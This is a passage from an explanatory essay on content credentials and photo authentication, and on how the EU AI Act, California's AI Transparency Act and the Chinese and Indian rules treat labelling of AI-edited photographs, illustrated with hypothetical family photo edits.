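InfoQ reports the objection that Apple's promise also depends on its servers working as described. MacRumors' *iOS 27 Hints at 'Apple Reference Image' Photo Authentication* (2026) describes a privacy notice in a test version of the software. According to the notice, the phone sends the servers the raw image and the sensor's hardware identifiers, and Apple receives sensor data, a hash and the results of the checks. 9to5Mac reports that the design keeps the raw photograph from Apple. However, revoking every picture from one sensor presumably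 requires some way to connect those pictures, even if outsiders can't see the connection.

People who do not sign their pictures face a different risk. Suppose 10% of the pictures sent to a newsroom are fake, no fake has a valid camera signature, and a share $s$ of the genuine pictures do. The chance that an unsigned picture is fake is then

$$P(\text{fake} \mid \text{unsigned}) = \frac{0.1}{0.1 + 0.9\,(1 - s)}$$

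If only 5% of genuine pictures arrive with a signature, the chance that an unsigned picture is fake is 10.5%, so a missing signature is almost no evidence of fakery. If 95% arrive with one, the chance rises to 69%. An editor would then be right to check unsigned pictures more carefully, but many would still come from honest people with old phones or messaging apps that had removed the signature.

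This would give liars a new excuse to dismiss real footage, such as an official who rejects a genuine video of a shooting because it has no signature, even if several other cameras recorded the same event. Gregory recalls that his group began building tools for trustworthy capture partly because people were calling real footage from Syria fake. Signing helps witnesses whose phones support it, but may make it harder for other witnesses to be believed.

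Lynch and Hanna defend Google's approach by arguing that if companies label only AI content, people may assume that everything without a label is genuine. Google therefore wants to separate media with verifiable proof of how it was made from media without such proof. This keeps people from treating unlabelled pictures as real, but it helps only if they don't start treating them as fake instead.

### How labels change belief

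Gordon Pennycook and colleagues demonstrated the effect that worries Google in a 2020 study, in which they asked people which news headlines they would consider sharing. A group that saw no labels would consider sharing 29.8% of the false headlines. Another group, which saw warnings on some of the false headlines, would consider sharing 16.1% of those but 36.2% of the false ones without warnings. When the researchers also marked some true headlines as true, the figure for unmarked false headlines fell to 26.9%.

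This supports labelling ordinary camera pictures as well as AI images. But the marks in that experiment concerned whether a headline was true, while Content Credentials only describe how someone made a picture. A real photograph with a false caption could have perfect credentials, and people might trust it more because they read the mark as approval.

Sacha Altay and Fabrizio Gilardi studied labels that describe how content was made. In their 2024 experiments with nearly 5,000 people in the United States and Britain, participants rated headlines labeled "AI-generated" as less accurate, whether the headlines were true or false and whether a person or an AI had written them. The label lowered ratings about a third as much as a "false" label did. Participants apparently assumed that AI had written the headlines without human help. If people read "Edited with AI tools" the same way, they may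 distrust a whole photograph because its owner erased a coffee mug.

The closest test of Content Credentials is a 2023 experiment by Kevin Feng and colleagues, two of whom worked on the technology at Adobe. They showed 595 people in the United States and Britain pictures and videos in a social media feed, with and without provenance details. The details often made people trust deceptive media less, especially when they showed that someone had combined several pictures. This is the strongest evidence that Content Credentials can work as intended, although participants saw the details in the feed without having to search for them in an information panel.

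When the records were incomplete or invalid, however, some participants stopped believing genuine media because they mistook a problem with the record for a problem with the picture. It is easy to invalidate a record by accident. If someone brightens a signed photograph in an old app that doesn't update its history, Google Photos may report that the credentials were "incorrectly modified", even though everything in the photograph is real.

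## European and Californian rules on labelling edited photographs

For years Google and Apple decided for themselves whether to mark an edited photograph. Since August 2026, laws in the European Union and California have required companies to mark some AI edits. Phone software changes every photograph a phone takes, so legislators can't sensibly require a label for every software change. The European requirement depends mainly on whether an edit changes what a picture means, and the Californian one on whether generative AI made the change.

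### Hidden marks and visible labels in Europe

The European rules are in Article 50 of the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence. According to the European Union's *Transparency obligations for certain AI systems*, Article 50(2) requires providers, the companies that supply AI tools, to ensure that AI output is "marked in a machine-readable format and detectable as artificially generated or manipulated". The mark can be invisible, such as a watermark or signed metadata. The duty does not apply if the tool only assists with standard editing or does not substantially alter the picture or its meaning.

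Article 50(4) applies to deployers, the people and organisations that use AI tools professionally. A deployer who makes a deepfake has to label it in a way that viewers notice without special software, so the provider's hidden mark is not enough. The Act's definition of a deepfake includes any AI-altered image that resembles existing people, objects, places or events and would falsely appear authentic or truthful, so even an altered photograph of a lake could qualify.

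A family has no such duty, because the Act exempts people who use AI for purely personal, non-professional purposes. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) apply this exemption even to deepfakes that private individuals post on social media. Someone who regularly earns money from an activity counts as a professional. The exemption covers only the user, so if a family makes a deepfake for its Christmas card, the company that supplied the tool still has to mark the picture.

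Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has applied since 2 August 2026, but providers of generative tools already on the market had until 2 December to start marking their output under the AI Omnibus, an amending law adopted in July. Nobody has to mark pictures edited before August. A company that breaks the rules risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, though smaller companies face the lower of the two.

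Providers must also give people a way to detect their marks. The Commission prefers software that runs on the viewer's device. For watermarks, however, it accepts a company's own detector or a third party's until a common standard exists, provided the detector works with other companies' systems. This may permit Apple's current reliance on Google's website to check its watermark.

In June, the European Commission's *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content* (2026) announced a voluntary code that gives more technical detail. According to the law firm PLMJ, the code combines signed, time-stamped metadata with an invisible watermark. It also suggests logging, as well as fingerprinting, which lets a company recognise its own output later.

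Jones Day's *European Commission Publishes Final Code of Practice* (2026) expects the code to become an important reference point. According to the AI Omnibus, however, such codes have limited legal effect, and a company that follows one is not presumed to comply with the law. The practical benefit is easier supervision, because authorities will mainly check whether signatories follow an approved code. Other companies have to explain how their own methods meet the law.

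### Providers, platforms and cameras in California

California passed its AI Transparency Act, SB 942, in 2024 and amended it through AB 853 in 2025, before any of its duties had taken effect. According to the official summary in the California Legislature's *California AI Transparency Act*, the amendment delayed the original duties until August 2026 and added duties for large platforms and camera makers. It also covers websites that host other companies' AI systems.

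| Who | What they have to do | From |
|---|---|---|
| Providers of generative AI with more than a million monthly users | Offer a visible label, include a hidden disclosure and supply a detection tool | 2 August 2026 |
| Large online platforms | Detect provenance data in the content they distribute and show it to users | 1 January 2027 |
| Platforms that host generative AI systems | Not knowingly offer a system that lacks the required disclosures | 1 January 2027 |
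| Makers of cameras, phones and voice recorders | Offer hidden information about the device and time, and include it by default | Devices first produced for sale in the state from 1 January 2028 |

The penalty in California is $5,000 per violation, and Mayer Brown (2025) explains that each day counts as a separate violation. A violation that lasted a year would therefore cost about $1.8 million plus legal fees, far below Europe's maximum.

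The platform rule addresses a weakness of signed photographs, which often lose their records when people share them. According to Orrick (2025), it covers public-facing social networks, file-sharing services, mass messaging platforms and search engines with more than two million monthly users. In Europe, the Commission merely encourages platforms that only pass on other people's content to preserve the marks. California's rule could help the grandmother if she sees the father's lake picture on a social network. It might not help if he sends it in a private family chat, because a messaging service may not count as public-facing when used that way.

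The camera rule covers phones (Mondaq, *New obligations under the California AI Transparency Act and companion chatbot law*). Under the text from the California Legislature (2025), a new phone must give its owner "the option to include" a hidden disclosure and must embed one by default, which seems to mean that the feature starts switched on and the owner can turn it off. The disclosure lists the manufacturer, the device and its version, and the time and date when the device created or altered the picture. Manufacturers must comply only as far as this is technically feasible and fits widely adopted standards.

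Google's Pixel 10 already signs every JPEG that its camera app takes. Apple's Reference mode would not satisfy the rule by itself, because it is off until the owner turns it on. Phones have long recorded their name and the time in ordinary metadata, which anyone can change, so the rule will achieve little if such metadata turns out to satisfy it. The required information also does not show whether the phone added detail that was not in the scene. A picture of the Moon with added craters would comply if the phone and time were recorded correctly.

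### Four edits to family photographs

Suppose the father from the lake brightens a dark picture, removes a stranger, replaces his daughter's scowl with a smile from another frame, and adds sunshine to a grey afternoon. European rules do not require him, as a private person, to label any of these four edits, and California's rules apply to companies. The table shows the likely legal position of the company that supplied the tool.

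| Edit | Must the company add a hidden mark in Europe? | Do California's rules for AI providers apply? |
|---|---|---|
| Brightening | No, unless it is extreme enough to change the meaning | No, if ordinary software does it |
| Removing a stranger | It depends on whether the stranger matters to the picture | Yes, if a generative model fills the gap |
| Swapping in a face | Probably | Unclear, because the camera recorded the face |
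| Adding sunshine | Probably, if the tool invents a blue sky | Yes, if a generative model does it |

The Commission's guidelines list brightening, small colour corrections, noise reduction and red-eye removal as exempt. This is looser than newsroom practice, where even red-eye removal can break the rules.

Removing the stranger is a harder case, because the Commission says standard editing does not involve generating new content, and the patch of shore behind the stranger is new. The provider can still rely on the exemption for changes that are not substantial, since the guidelines require a mark for removing people only when this "changes meaning and substance of the content". The guidelines also list removing a passer-by as a change that may be too minor to create a deepfake. That example concerns the deployer's label, not the provider's mark, but it suggests the Commission would not be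 much concerned about the lake picture.

Software can't identify which strangers in a photograph will matter. The man Ana's app erased from the café doorway looked like any other passer-by, and he became important only because of the fight, which her picture did not show. A company that wants to be safe will mark every removal. The law allows this, and it is also better for anyone who later needs to check a picture.

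Swapping the daughter's face probably requires a mark because the guidelines list both "face replacement" and composites that change how a picture represents people or events. A company could argue that the Commission meant putting one person's face on another, and that correcting a blink changes nothing important. That argument is good for a blink but poor for the birthday portrait, because the swap hid a quarrel. Google already describes such pictures as composites in their metadata, but it classes them as non-generative, and nobody has settled whether this metadata makes them detectable as manipulated.

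In California, the same classification could take the portrait outside the rules altogether, since the act covers systems that generate synthetic content. The act is also unclear about the other edits. Providers must offer a visible label for pictures that their systems created or altered, but the requirement for a hidden disclosure refers to AI-generated content that their systems created. It is debatable whether a real photograph with one invented patch belongs in that group, and the act has no list of exempt edits like Europe's to help decide.

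The guidelines do not mention changing the weather. Slightly warmer light would probably count as a small colour correction, but an invented blue sky is new content and shows weather that did not occur. The edit that the daughter later mistakes for a memory should therefore need a mark under the European rules. A company might still argue that the weather does not affect the meaning of a family picture. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

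If the owner of a lakeside hotel put the sunny picture on its website, the owner would be a deployer and might have to label it visibly. The guidelines accept replacing a background in advertising for clearly aesthetic purposes, such as showing a real car in front of invented scenery, but they treat an image as a deepfake if it makes a product look better than it is. The hotel's picture might do that, because guests are partly paying for the lake. Newspapers face a stricter test, since the Commission warns that substantial AI editing of the background can make a news photograph misleading.

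### Large inventions on the exempt list

Some of the Commission's examples are hard to reconcile with its explanation. The exempt edits include completing the edges of an image and filling in pixels to change its proportions, which together nearly describe Apple's Extend tool. At its maximum setting, Extend can generate more than a third of the final picture. The Commission may have meant only narrow strips, since it also refers to "other non-substantive edits", but it gives no maximum size.

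Sharpening "for enhanced clarity" is exempt too. This exemption makes more sense for a method that strengthens edges already in the picture than for a generative zoom that makes an unreadable number plate readable, possibly with the wrong characters. A wrong character changes the meaning of the picture, so the company should mark it, but could conclude that it need not if it considers only the name of the operation. The legal test would work better if it also depended on how much of the result the camera had recorded.

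### Chinese and Indian rules

China's labelling measures took effect on 1 September 2025. They require hidden labels in the metadata of AI-generated content and visible labels on several kinds of it, including pictures from services that swap faces or significantly alter what an image shows. People who post AI-generated content online must declare it, and unlike Europe's rules, the measures have no general exemption for personal use. They also have no express exemption for routine editing, although the word "significantly" leaves some room for small changes. If the father posted the sunny picture in China, he might have to declare it.

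India's amended rules, in force since 20 February 2026, are closer to Europe's on editing. They exclude routine or good-faith edits, such as colour adjustment and noise reduction, that do not materially alter the substance, context or meaning of the original. Large social media companies must ask users whether their uploads are synthetic and label those that are. Someone who only wants a tidier picture is not exempt if the edit changes its meaning, so the father's sunshine raises the same question in India as in Europe.

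### What labels leave out

Complaints about Meta's "Made with AI" label showed why labelling too much is a problem. To avoid this, the European rules exempt routine edits and keep the provider's mark hidden from anyone who doesn't check for it. This fails if a social network turns every hidden mark into the same visible label, as Meta did. The Commission encourages platforms to tell users about the marks, but the marks need not record whether an edit removed a speck or added a crowd.

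A hidden mark also does little for people who don't suspect that a picture has been edited. The AI Act requires companies to inform people by the time they are first exposed to the content. For hidden marks, the Commission interprets first exposure as the moment when someone chooses to check the picture with the detector. A girl who sees a photograph with an edited blue sky on the kitchen wall for ten years is therefore not legally "exposed" to it until she doubts it enough to check.

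Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, defended the rules in a press release reproduced in *European Commission published the final Code of Practice* (ChatGPT Is Eating the World, 2026). She said Europeans "have a right to know whether what they see, hear or read" was made or altered by AI, especially when it can shape public debate. This focus on public debate helps explain why families are exempt. The exemption seems right, because making parents label their albums would be intrusive and almost impossible to enforce, but it means the law protects public information much better than private memory.

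Because of the exemptions, a picture without a mark may still have been edited with AI. It may also have lost its mark or be older than the rules. Slaughter and May's *Transparency of AI-generated content* suggests that, in theory, the rules should let people tell AI-altered content from the rest, but people can't rely on that for unmarked pictures.

Another objection is that Article 50 looks at how a picture was changed rather than whether it misleads. There is no indication that anyone used AI on the Princess of Wales's portrait, so the same edits made in Europe today would need no mark under the AI Act. Nor would a staged photograph or a real one with a false caption. The Commission's guidelines partly address this by referring to the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. Among other measures, it suggests that very large platforms prominently mark misleading images, whatever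 tool people used to make them. A practical reason to start with the method is that software can record that it used a generative model but can't tell whether a caption is true.

That reason counts against Europe's exemption, which depends on whether an edit changes a picture's meaning. It would be simpler for companies to add a hidden mark whenever a model invents part of a picture, and to record roughly how much it invented. Platforms could save visible labels for large changes. More pictures would carry marks, but a mark would be less likely to make a small edit, such as erasing a coffee mug, look fraudulent.

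Neither Europe nor California requires an editing app to keep the original, which the girl or a court would need to establish what was there. The Commission says that providers need not record a picture's full history. People sometimes edit a photograph to remove something, such as a former partner or a child's address on a parcel, and a law that made every app attach the original to the edited copy would expose what they had removed. Requiring apps to keep the original privately for the owner, who could still delete it, would avoid most of that problem.
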